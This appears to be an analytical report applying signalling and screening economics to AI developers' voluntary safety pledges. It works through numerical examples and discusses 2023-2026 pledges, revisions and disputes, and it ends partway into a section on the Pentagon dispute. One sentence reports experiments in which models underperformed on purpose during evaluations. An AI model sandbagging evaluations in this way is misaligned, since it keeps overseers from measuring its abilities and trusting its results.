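# Can voluntary safety commitments distinguish careful AI developers from careless ones if they can be revised?

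## What do AI developers promise, and what can outsiders not see?

A voluntary safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about safety measures that no law required the developer to make. The companies that build the most capable AI models have made many such promises since 2023. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results and guard the models against theft. Some have also said they would stop work on a model they could not make safe. Most of the companies have kept the right to change their promises. Customers, employees, investors and governments still treat the promises as evidence about the company, but a company willing to give up very little for safety can publish much the same words as one willing to give up a great deal. Economists have studied this kind of problem since 1970, mostly in used-car sales, hiring and insurance.

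### What the promises say

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of July 2023 set out eight promises by companies that make generative AI. In one of the more concrete promises, each company commits to publishing a report with every significant new model, covering the safety evaluations it ran, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). Other items promise effort but no particular result. For example, the companies will "work toward" sharing information about risks. Items about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the company's current best, so a new model that only matches the current best is not covered. The companies "intend" to keep the promises until there is regulation on the same issues, but the text sets no penalty for stopping earlier and does not require a company to get anyone's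 permission.

Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy specifying which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the strongest promise, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring its risks below the thresholds, according to the full text in AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents.

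Read literally, that is a promise to give up a product, which could cost far more than publishing a report. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and under the same text the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future". A company that changes its approach owes the public an explanation but does not need anyone's agreement.

Most of the detail in AI developers' promises is in their safety frameworks. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Much of their content consists of if-then commitments, under which a company adds a given safeguard if a model shows a given dangerous ability. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has a "Critical" tier for models that could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm. If a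 model reaches that tier, OpenAI is to halt further development until its safeguards meet a matching standard. Such rules can have visible effects. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability, and that a significant number of computing jobs remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require developers to disclose certain information about how they manage risk. OpenAI accordingly has a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The older document still describes the company's own approach, including the practices that go beyond legal requirements, which are the only ones that are still voluntary.

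### What stays hidden

Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this never reaches the public. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, credits the leading labs with investing more in safety than any law required, but says outsiders learn only what the labs choose to disclose.

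The most important unknown in judging a pledge is how much delay or lost revenue the developer would accept to reduce risks to other people. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a developer that reduces these risks has to pay for testing and research, may have to sell a less capable product or give up a lucrative one, and may lose the advantage of being first. Sales will not necessarily cover these costs. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver, but a manufacturer that answers only to its customers has too little reason to consider the pedestrians. Askell and colleagues expect AI companies to underinvest in safety in the same way when the harm falls on people who are not their customers.

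A developer's *type* is its willingness to accept commercial losses for the sake of safety, which outsiders can't directly observe. Suppose two labs each discover, a week before launch, that a new model might help criminals break into hospital networks. Three more months of work would probably fix the problem, but a rival is about to release something similar. One lab delays its launch to do the work, and the other releases the model on schedule. Until that week they may have looked identical to outsiders, with the same safety team and the same framework on the website. This report calls the first lab "careful" and the second "careless", though real willingness comes in degrees and can change with a new chief executive or a bad year for funding. Askell and colleagues also simplify. They often treat companies as driven solely by profit, which they don't find plausible, so that they can study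 a kind of worst case.

A developer's type, careful or careless, is easy to confuse with the safety of a particular model, which may be unclear even to the company that built it. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed during evaluations, and they warn that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. Better tests and outside inspectors would help show how safe a model is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors with deep access to non-public information, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". An auditor could establish that a company ran every test it promised, but could learn much less about what the company will do next year if a failed test threatens its lead over a rival. The company's leaders have a better idea of that than anyone outside, though probably not a perfect one.

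A careless developer may still have a safe model, because the model is too weak to do much damage or because the safeguards happened to be cheap, while a careful developer may be unlucky and have an unsafe one. An episode from August 2026 shows how hard it is to tell from a single event whether a developer is careful. OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in training and announced new security procedures, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's response that its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. OpenAI may have been more willing to give up time, or it may have had the worse problem, and the pause is consistent with both explanations.

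### Lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how hidden quality affects a market. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon (a bad car), but buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, and buyers offer less.

In Akerlof's numerical version, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 want to sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. At any other positive price, the average car on offer is also worth less to buyers than the price, so nobody trades, even though buyers value the cars more than their owners do.

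This is a case of *adverse selection*, the tendency of an offer or label to attract the worse types when quality is hidden. Suppose a government gave easier access to public contracts to any company that called itself a responsible AI developer. A careless company would get the same benefit as a careful one without paying for any safety work. Akerlof's diagnosis applies almost unchanged, because when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mainly to the whole group and hardly at all to the seller who supplied it.

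The analogy is imperfect. The buyer of a lemon has to drive it, but many of the people a careless AI developer might harm never bought anything from it, so its customers may not care much whether it is careful. A developer can also choose to become more or less careful, whereas the owner of a bad car cannot make it a good one just by deciding to.

### How types come to light

The *audience* is anyone who treats a developer better if they think it is careful, such as an engineer who turns down a higher salary to work at a lab she trusts. Customers, investors, governments and rival developers can also be part of the audience, and they may interpret the same announcement differently.

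Economists have described two ways an audience might learn a developer's type, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives the standard account of both. In *signalling*, the informed side moves first and makes a sacrifice that reveals its type. In Michael Spence's example, able workers might get a degree to stand out even if it taught them nothing useful, provided that studying took them less effort than it took others. An AI developer would be signalling if it chose, without being asked, to delay a profitable launch to give outside testers another two months. In *screening*, the uninformed side moves first by offering a menu from which different types choose differently. Insurers do this when they offer full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one, since people who expect few accidents are more willing to go without full cover.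 A government would be screening AI developers if it offered them a choice between a large contract with on-site inspectors and a small contract without them.

If only careful developers accept the inspectors, the outcome is *separating*, because careful and careless developers act differently and the audience can tell them apart. In a *pooling* outcome, both act alike and the audience can't tell which is which. A pledge that is easy to sign and can be broken without consequence encourages pooling, because every developer has a reason to sign. Sixteen companies signed the same text in Seoul, which is consistent with pooling but would also have happened if all sixteen were careful.

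Researchers disagree about whether a published promise is a signal at all. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that statements of ethical commitment cannot show ethical intent on their own, because they would first have to correlate reliably with ethical conduct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more hopeful. It classes public commitments to test AI models as a costly signal that ties the sender's hands, because backing down would bring political, reputational or financial losses. The disagreement comes down to whether developers would actually suffer those losses. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, supports such commitments as a first step but thinks that companies can withdraw at will with minimal immediate repercussions.

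A promise can change in two ways, and each has a different effect on what outsiders can learn from it. In a *renegotiation*, both sides agree to the change, as when a developer and a government agency replace an outdated test in their contract. In a *unilateral revision*, the developer changes its own pledge without anyone else's consent. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

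### Revealing and changing

When a developer makes a pledge and then behaves well, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the pledge changed its behavior or showed what the developer was already like.

Scholars of international law have debated the same ambiguity. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) examined a promise that governments make to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under Article VIII of its treaty, to keep payments for trade and other current transactions free of restrictions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Countries that had signed restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 observations (26%), compared with 1,326 of 1,746 (76%) for countries that had not. However, among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they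 did so. During those years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed. Once von Stein adjusted for the unobserved reasons that lead a government to sign, the legal obligation itself appeared to have little effect on behaviour.

*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to von Stein, disputes the statistical method and argues that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. That must be right as a point of logic, and it applies to companies too. A developer may sign a commitment because it is already careful, and the commitment may later help its safety staff win an argument about a launch date.

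This kind of selection complicates research on whether treaties work, because its effect has to be removed from the data. But it also makes pledges useful for identifying careful AI developers, because a promise that only the willing make shows who is willing. Whether pledges can distinguish careful developers from careless ones therefore depends mainly on what they reveal about developers, and a pledge could reveal this without changing anyone's conduct.

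Signing Article VIII was a plausible way to sort countries because the IMF generally urged them to sign only after they had cut their restrictions, and they could not formally reverse the decision. The White House and Seoul texts set no comparable test for joining, and they leave companies free to change their approach. Dropping a pledge removes the restraint on a careless developer if nothing else held it back. A careful developer may behave exactly as before after rewriting its pledge, but outsiders lose a reason to expect that.

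## When does a pledge tell careful developers from careless ones?

The simplest case to analyse is a developer that must keep its pledge and cannot change it after signing. Economists have had a model that fits this case since the 1970s, though few AI developers are in that position.

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) gives a numerical example of workers who study only to stand out. Some applicants will produce 1 and others 2, and the employer can see how much education each has but not how productive each will be. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units will produce 2 and everyone else will produce 1, and pays them accordingly. Getting 1.5 units would raise any applicant's wage by 1. This costs a more productive applicant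 0.75, so she gets the education, but it would cost a less productive applicant 1.5, so he gets none. Spence calls this an equilibrium because the employer's beliefs lead applicants to make choices that confirm those beliefs when the employer later sees how the new staff perform.

The result depends on education being less of a burden for more productive applicants. If it were equally burdensome for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Economists call this requirement the *single-crossing condition*. Here, it means that making a safety pledge stricter burdens the careful developer less than the careless one.

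A safety pledge is probably harder on careless developers than on careful ones. Suppose a pledge requires four weeks of testing before each new model is released. A careful developer might have tested for three weeks anyway, so the pledge delays its launch by only one week, while a careless developer that would have launched immediately is delayed by all four. The careful developer also cares about the harm that the tests prevent, which makes up for some of its lost sales.

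But the condition can fail if nobody checks the quality of the tests. The careless developer can then run a few easy ones and keep preparing its launch, while the careful developer tests properly and spends more. Costs also differ for reasons unrelated to carefulness. For example, a month's delay probably costs the company with the best model on the market more than the company with the fifth best.

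### A worked example

Here is the model with made-up numbers. Let *s* be the strictness of a pledge. Each unit of strictness lowers the careful developer's payoff by 10 and the careless one's by 20. Either developer gains *V* = 60 in contracts, recruits and goodwill if the audience is certain it is careful. The gain is proportional to the audience's confidence, so a developer that seems 40% likely to be careful gets 24.

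Suppose the audience treats every developer that signs a pledge of strictness *s* as careful and every other developer as careless. A developer that doesn't sign gets 0. The careless developer would get 60 − 20*s* from signing, so it has no reason to sign once *s* reaches 60/20 = 3. The careful developer gets 60 − 10*s*, so it is willing to sign until *s* reaches 60/10 = 6. A pledge with a strictness between 3 and 6 therefore separates them. (At exactly 3 the careless developer is indifferent, and the usual convention is to assume that it stays out.)

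| Strictness of the pledge | Careful developer's net gain if thought careful | Careless developer's net gain if thought careful | Who wants to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | Both |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | Careful only |
| 5 | 10 | −40 | Careful only |
| 7 | −10 | −80 | Neither |

In June 2026, a US executive order called on AI companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The White House had reportedly cut this from 90 days after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If 30 days of delay were one unit of strictness, the 90-day version would have been just strict enough to separate careful companies from careless ones, while both would want to sign the 30-day version. Nobody knows how much of a burden the delay really is for either type, and the government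 proposed this term, whereas in Spence's model the informed side chooses it. Still, a shorter test is easier for a careless company to accept, so taking part reveals less about whether a company is careful.

The careful developer does not always benefit from separation. At *s* = 3, it nets 60 − 30 = 30 by separating. If nobody made a pledge, the audience would treat all developers alike, and each would get 60 times the share of developers that are careful. Separating is therefore better for the careful developer if that share is 0.4, since it would otherwise get 24, but worse if the share is 0.6, since it would otherwise get 36.

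Spence shows that the better type can gain from signalling only if the worse type's share of the population is larger than the ratio of the better type's cost to the worse type's. Here that ratio is 10/20, so more than half of developers must be careless. A wider gap in costs lets a smaller pledge separate the two types. If strictness cost the careless developer 40 per unit, a pledge of *s* = 1.5 would be enough to deter it. The careful developer would then net 45, and would gain from separating unless more than three quarters of developers were careful. So careful developers have more reason to make a costly pledge when outsiders trust fewer developers.

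The careless developer loses from separation either way, since it gets 0 instead of 24 or 36. The public's interest differs from the developers' because extra strictness in a safety pledge may prevent an accident even if it is wasted as a signal. In Spence's example, by contrast, education beyond the minimum needed for sorting is pure waste.

### Why *s* = 3?

The example assumed a particular rule for audiences, but other rules work just as well. If audiences believed only pledges of strictness 5, careful developers would sign at 5 and net 10, and careless ones would stay out, which would confirm the belief. Nobody would sign at 4, so audiences would never find out that 4 was enough. There are infinitely many such equilibria at strictness levels between 3 and 6.

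In other equilibria, the audience learns nothing from the pledge. Suppose 60% of developers are careful, and the audience assumes any developer that refuses to sign is careless but thinks no better of signers than of the average developer. Signing is then worth 36, so a careless developer will sign any pledge that costs it less than that, which means any strictness up to 1.8. Every developer signs, and none can stop without looking careless. Spence showed that employers can likewise keep an education requirement from which they learn nothing, even if education costs everyone the same. A pledge that every large AI company has signed might persist for this reason alone.

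It is also possible that nobody makes a pledge. With the same 60% share, each developer gets 36 without one. If audiences are impressed only by pledges stricter than 2.4, even a careful developer would get less than 36 by making one.

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a way to rule out some of these outcomes in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). Their *intuitive criterion* limits what the audience may believe when it sees a move nobody was expected to make. Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Signaling Games* (2024), give the steps. The audience first works out which types could gain from the surprising move if it reacted as favourably as it reasonably could. If only the careful type could gain, the audience should conclude that the developer is careful. If a careful developer would then want to make the move, the original equilibrium fails.

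In the equilibrium where careful developers sign at a strictness of 5, one of them could do better by signing at 3.5. A careless developer would lose 10 by signing at 3.5 even if everyone then thought it careful, so the audience should infer that a developer who does this is careful. The careful developer then nets 25 instead of 10, so the equilibrium at 5 fails. The same argument rules out every equilibrium at a strictness above 3.

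The criterion also rules out the outcome in which nobody makes a pledge. Suppose again that 60% of developers are careful and that every developer gets 36 when nobody pledges. One developer then announces a pledge of strictness 2. A careless developer could get at most 20 by doing this, while a careful one could get 40, so the audience should believe that the developer is careful. Other careful developers then follow. Any developer that hasn't signed is now obviously careless and gets 0, so careless developers would gain by making the same pledge. To keep them out, the careful developers have to raise the strictness to 3, which leaves them with 30, less than the 36 they had before anyone made a pledge.

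With two types, only separation at *s* = 3 survives. Wolitzky notes that this argument fails with three or more types, and theorists then need stronger assumptions to reach a single answer. He also reports an objection called the Stiglitz critique. The criterion works as if a developer could give a speech explaining its surprising move, but if developers can give such speeches, the model should include them, and what audiences infer from them, from the start. In the example, the first careful developer expected to get 40 because it compared its pledge with a world in which audiences inferred nothing from silence, but its own pledge changed what they would infer.

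A careful developer may also be unable to make a pledge strict enough to set it apart from careless ones. For example, its investors might refuse to let it promise anything very expensive. Noldeke and Van Damme (1990), in *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market*, show that if the strongest possible signal is too weak, full separation is impossible and the intuitive criterion no longer picks a single outcome. They then apply a stronger criterion that does pick one.

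In the pledge example, suppose that 40% of developers are careful and that no pledge can be stricter than 2. Under Noldeke and Van Damme's result, all of the careful developers sign, and so do a third of the careless ones. Two thirds of the signatories are then careful, so a signature is worth 40, the same as it costs a careless developer. A signature therefore raises the audience's confidence that a developer is careful from 40% to 67%. Real pledges may often provide partial evidence of this kind.

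### Promises that cost nothing

If strictness costs neither type anything, both will sign, however large the reward. Game theorists call such messages *cheap talk*. A high cost also fails to separate the two types if it is the same for both and they value the reward equally. If each unit of strictness cost both developers 20, both would want to sign any pledge with a strictness below 3, and neither would want to sign one above 3.

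Cheap talk can still inform people who want the same thing. Rosenstock begins with a game in which one player sees how a coin landed and sends one of two messages to another, who must guess heads or tails. Both players win if the guess is right. If they start without a common language, they usually develop one, either because they learn from their mistakes or because players who communicate badly die out. An AI developer is in a different position, because it benefits from seeming careful whether or not it is.

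Rosenstock then adds conflicting interests, noise and changing meanings to the game, mostly through verbal argument. The paper has no new theorem and no data on AI companies, so it is better read as a way of thinking about signals than as evidence about them. Its most useful idea for judging pledges is *fakeability*, or how easily someone can send a false signal. A gazelle must be agile to leap high in front of a predator, so the leap is hard to fake. Bright colours on a frog suggest poison, but some harmless frogs have them too. When a signal is easy to fake, making it costly to send can keep it reliable, provided the cost is not too heavy for honest senders. Rosenstock bases this on an earlier model, developed with O'Connor, in which players apologise after failing to cooperate. Apologies kept cooperation going if they were costly or hard to fake, but only when the same players met often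 enough.

Vague promises are easy to fake. Rosenstock compares traders who sell by weight with traders who use a loose unit such as a bushel. A trader who passes off 2 kg of rice as 5 kg has plainly cheated, but one who sells slightly smaller bushels each year can go undetected for a long time. The White House commitment to "work toward" sharing information about risks has the same weakness. A careless company could hold one meeting and say it had kept the promise, while a careful company might build an expensive reporting system. The promise would then cost the careful company more, but it can distinguish the two only if it costs the careless company more.

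Rosenstock doubts that asking for commitments is the right approach, since every company wants credit for making one and would like to avoid the burden of carrying it out. The paper suggests watching what companies visibly do in the ordinary course of business and looking for general signs of trustworthiness. This seems sensible, but once audiences reward some visible habit, companies have a reason to fake it, as Rosenstock also warns.

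### What real pledge terms cost

Researchers in international relations have classified costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether it can avoid doing so. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A leader *sinks costs* by incurring them up front, for instance by mobilising troops, and *ties hands* by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for instance by making a public threat that voters will remember.

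*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more. *Instalment costs* are fixed costs that fall due in the future, such as the upkeep of a foreign base. The sender pays *reducible costs* up front but can recover them by doing what it said it would. CSET applied all four types to AI in 2023. AI developers' pledges and decisions fit them roughly as follows.

| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Example |
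|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Up front, whatever it does later | Giving up sales by holding back a finished model |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Promising not to deploy a model above a risk threshold |
| Instalment | Later, in stages | Publishing a safety report with every significant new model |
| Reducible | Up front, but recoverable if it keeps its word | Buying early the security equipment that its own framework will require |

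These costs differ in how well they separate careful developers from careless ones. If a sunk cost is the same for everyone, it separates them only if careful developers gain more from being believed. In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not releasing to the public because of its cyberattack abilities. Selected technology partners got access so that they could prepare their defences, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model from the public, but a careless developer might have done the same if it expected to be blamed for attacks or if the partners were paying well. The decision is evidence of carefulness only to the extent that a careless company would have found it harder to make.

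Tying hands looks better in theory than sinking costs, because a careful developer expects to keep its word and so avoid the penalty. In Fearon's models, leaders do better on average by tying hands, and they never bluff with either method. He called it a puzzle that this logic against bluffing does not hold in every real case. For an AI developer, the penalty is mostly lost reputation. Spence deliberately left reputation out of his analysis of job applicants, because they enter the market too rarely to build one. The few leading AI developers face the same audiences with every new model, so they have more to lose from a broken promise than his applicants did.

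Most of the detailed terms in AI pledges, such as tests and reports for each new model, are instalment costs. Quek points out that a sender may stop meeting these costs, and that such a signal may need tied hands to back it up. A promise to test every future model is worth less if the developer can drop it before the expensive tests are due.

Reducible costs come closest to satisfying the single-crossing condition by design. A developer that intends to meet strict security rules will need security equipment anyway, so buying it early costs little extra, while one that intends to ignore the rules wastes its money. But good security also protects trade secrets, which careless companies value too. Spence warned that if education is too productive for its cost, everyone will get a lot of it and it may stop working as a signal. Security spending is therefore informative only where it exceeds what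 a company would spend to protect its own business.

CSET lists licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms among its examples of sunk costs. A government would impose these on every company, so complying with them would show little about a developer's willingness to make sacrifices. A developer can, however, choose for itself to invest in AI models that are easier to interpret, which is CSET's example of a reducible cost.

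A real cost may be too small to make a pledge more credible. Quek asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatens war over a piece of territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it much more credible. Only reducible costs also raised credibility at the low level. Threats of war are very different from safety reports, and a government agency might judge an AI company more expertly than the public judges an imaginary country. But if audiences react to pledges in a similar way, a careful developer may get no credit for a modest sacrifice.

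The sacrifices and rewards will also change over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest worry that the stakes could grow until sacrifices that look large today seem trivial, so an aggressive government could act restrained until then. They also point out that most signalling models assume a fixed type, such as aggressive or restrained, whereas a government's type can change when it gets new leaders or its current ones change their minds.

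Both problems apply to companies. If the reward for being thought careful rose from 60 to 200 in the worked example, a careless developer would be willing to sign any pledge below *s* = 10, so a new signature at *s* = 3 would no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones. An old signature at *s* = 3 would still show that the developer was careful when it signed, but it may have had a different chief executive then.

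Rising costs cause a different problem, because even careful developers may stop signing strict pledges. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects that AI labs' voluntary commitments to share information with the US government will prove insufficient as transparency becomes more expensive. If the cost of strictness doubled for both developers in the example, to 20 and 40 per unit, the careful one would sign nothing stricter than 3, so neither would sign the pledge of strictness 4 that used to separate them.

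## Can customers, investors and governments do the sorting?

Those with contracts or money to offer are well placed to screen developers, because they can set the terms and see which developers accept. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analyzed what happens when insurers do this in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976).

A government could take the insurer's role by offering contracts and other benefits worth 60 to any developer that accepts safety terms of strictness 3, and nothing to anyone else. As in the signalling example, only the careful developer would accept, but it would no longer have to guess which pledge will impress its audience, because the government has specified the terms.

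A government could sort developers for less than 60. It only needs to pay more than 10 for each unit of strictness, so that careful developers accept, and no more than 20, so that careless ones don't. Paying 20 for a strictness of 1 would work. But the public can usually see who accepted. If customers and recruits then treat those developers as careful, and this is worth another 40, a careless developer would gain 60 at a cost of 20 and would accept too. The government therefore has to consider everything a developer would gain by accepting, including what it would gain from others.

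### When buyers compete

Suppose several large buyers each value a careful developer at 60 and a careless one at nothing, and 60% of developers are careful. A buyer that can't tell them apart might offer every developer 36, their average value, and ask for no safety terms. The table compares this offer with some others.

| Offer | Careful developer's net gain | Careless developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
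| 36, no safety terms | 36 | 36 |
| 50 for strictness 1 | 40 | 30 |
| 60 for strictness 3 | 30 | 0 |
| 33, no safety terms | 33 | 33 |

If a rival offers 50 for strictness 1, careful developers switch to the rival and careless ones stay with the first buyer. The rival pays 50 for developers worth 60. The first buyer is left paying 36 for developers worth nothing, so it has to withdraw its offer. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that a rival can break any pooling offer by asking for a little more of something that the better type finds easier to give.

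The separating offer, 60 for strictness 3, has a different weakness. It leaves careful developers with 30, while a buyer that pooled everyone could pay them up to 36. A buyer that offered 33 with no safety terms would attract both types and still make an average profit of 3 per developer. That would break the separating offer, but another rival could then break the pooled offer, so no set of offers is stable when 60% of developers are careful. If only 40% were careful, the average developer would be worth 24, no buyer could afford to pay more than 30, and the separating offer would be stable. The threshold is one half, the same as for whether careful developers gain from signalling.

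In 1977 the economist Charles Wilson proposed that pooling could survive if buyers thought one step further ahead. The rival that offers 50 for strictness 1 should expect the first buyer to withdraw. Careless developers would then come to the rival too, since a net gain of 30 is better than nothing. The rival would be paying 50 for developers worth 36 on average, so if it foresees this, it won't make the offer. A government that rewrites its procurement rules every few years may well look that far ahead, but a start-up choosing a model for its chatbot probably doesn't. Either way, safety terms are hardest to sustain when buyers think most developers are careful anyway.

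### Rewards that attract the wrong developers

Procurement is the simplest way to sort AI developers, since a buyer can put safety terms in a contract and let developers decide whether to bid. A government could also reduce legal liability for developers that accept safety requirements. SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed giving some protection from injury lawsuits to developers that chose to be certified by private bodies approved by the state.

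A careless developer may want this reward more than a careful one does, because it expects more lawsuits. Suppose the protection is worth 60 to a careful developer and 90 to a careless one. The careless developer would then accept any terms below a strictness of 90/20 = 4.5, so a strictness of 3 would no longer keep it out. Offering fewer inspections to companies that accept an audit would have a similar drawback, because the offer would appeal most to a company with something to hide.

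An insurer could avoid the problem by offering developers a choice between full and partial cover, but this choice would sort developers by the claims they expect rather than by their willingness to make sacrifices. A developer might expect few claims because its models are safe, or because its victims would struggle to prove who harmed them.

### Do users act on what they can see?

All these menus assume that somebody values careful development enough to pay for it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the related question of whether people avoid bad AI systems when quality is hidden. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether an image of skin showed cancer, and earned 30 coins (about 10 cents) for every correct answer. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI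 systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, depending on the group.

Groups that saw only the systems' names learned little over the 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Other groups also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and a third of the lemons. The score did not change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose between systems. With three lemons, it added about 36 coins for every ten decisions, worth a little more than one extra correct answer. With six lemons it added 24, and with nine the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

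In the group with six lemons, four of the ten systems were good, and all four were among the six with high scores. A high score therefore raised the chance that a system was good from 40% to 67%, just as a signature raised confidence in a developer in the earlier example. People benefited from the score even though some lemons could fake it. With nine lemons, only one in four high-scoring systems was good, and most participants would have done better to rely on themselves. Yet across the groups with nine lemons that saw no score or only the accuracy score, people still handed over about a third of their decisions. An audience that behaved this way would reward careless developers for a nearly worthless label.

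Better information did not fully solve the problem either. Another 30 people faced nine lemons but could see which system was good. They gave only 58% of their decisions to AI, although the good system was right nine times out of ten. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this. A careful developer might likewise prove its quality and still get less business than the models predict.

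In this experiment, a wrong answer cost the participant money and hurt nobody else. The results suggest that people will use a rough quality label when their own earnings depend on it. They don't show whether people would choose a more careful developer when the care protects strangers.

### Business customers who can't easily leave

A company that builds an AI model into its products has more reason than a casual user to check the developer's safety work, and more staff to do it. It may also find it harder to leave that developer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that sells an AI system to such a company. The vendor chooses how much to do to reduce harm and how easy its system is to audit. The buyer sees both choices and decides how closely to monitor the system in use.

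When a buyer monitors a vendor, it gathers evidence that a regulator can use to penalise the vendor and that the buyer can use to seek compensation or threaten to leave. If switching vendors is expensive, the threat to leave is weak, so the buyer gains less from monitoring and does less of it. The vendor then expects fewer penalties and does less to reduce harm.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the risk of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing, and removing it completely would be best for society. With a high switching cost, evidence lets the buyer recover only a tenth of its loss, so it hardly monitors, and the vendor reduces the risk only to 37%. With a lower switching cost, the buyer can recover half its loss and monitors more than three times as much, and the risk falls to 27%. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

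In both cases the vendor makes its system exactly as easy to audit as the buyer's procurement rules require, because anything more would cost money and help the regulator catch it. The model has only one vendor and no hidden types, but the same incentive could lead many vendors to meet the same minimum. A buyer who looked only at their paperwork would then learn nothing about which were careful. So buyers are best placed to sort vendors before they sign, while they can still walk away.

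Customers can also encourage safety by paying more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one developer that sells access to its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents and the developer does not, but it can charge them more for a safer model. The developer invests in safety before it bargains with each agency separately over the fee, and it gets only part of what the agencies gain.

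As a simplified example, suppose extra safety training would cost the developer $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. If the developer can charge fees worth only half of those savings, it gets $5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it does not do the training. The agencies would be better off paying for it together, but no single agency has a reason to pay for the other nine.

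Tsoy finds that the developer invests less in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit if the agencies still do some safety work of their own. If the developer does enough safety work that the agencies do none, it still underinvests when its bargaining power is low or the agencies do not compete very hard. When they compete fiercely, it can overinvest, because each agency will pay extra to avoid falling behind its rivals. The developer also invests more if it charges a subscription than if it charges for each unit of text, since a charge per unit makes the agencies use the model less.

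In the worked example, buyers might value carefulness at 60 while the developer collects only 30. A careful developer would then gain nothing from a pledge of strictness 3. A pledge of strictness 1.5 would still separate careful developers from careless ones, but the public would get a pledge half as strict. This reasoning applies to accidents that harm the customer. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers have even less reason to pay to prevent.

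### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions that many consumers seemed to like. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

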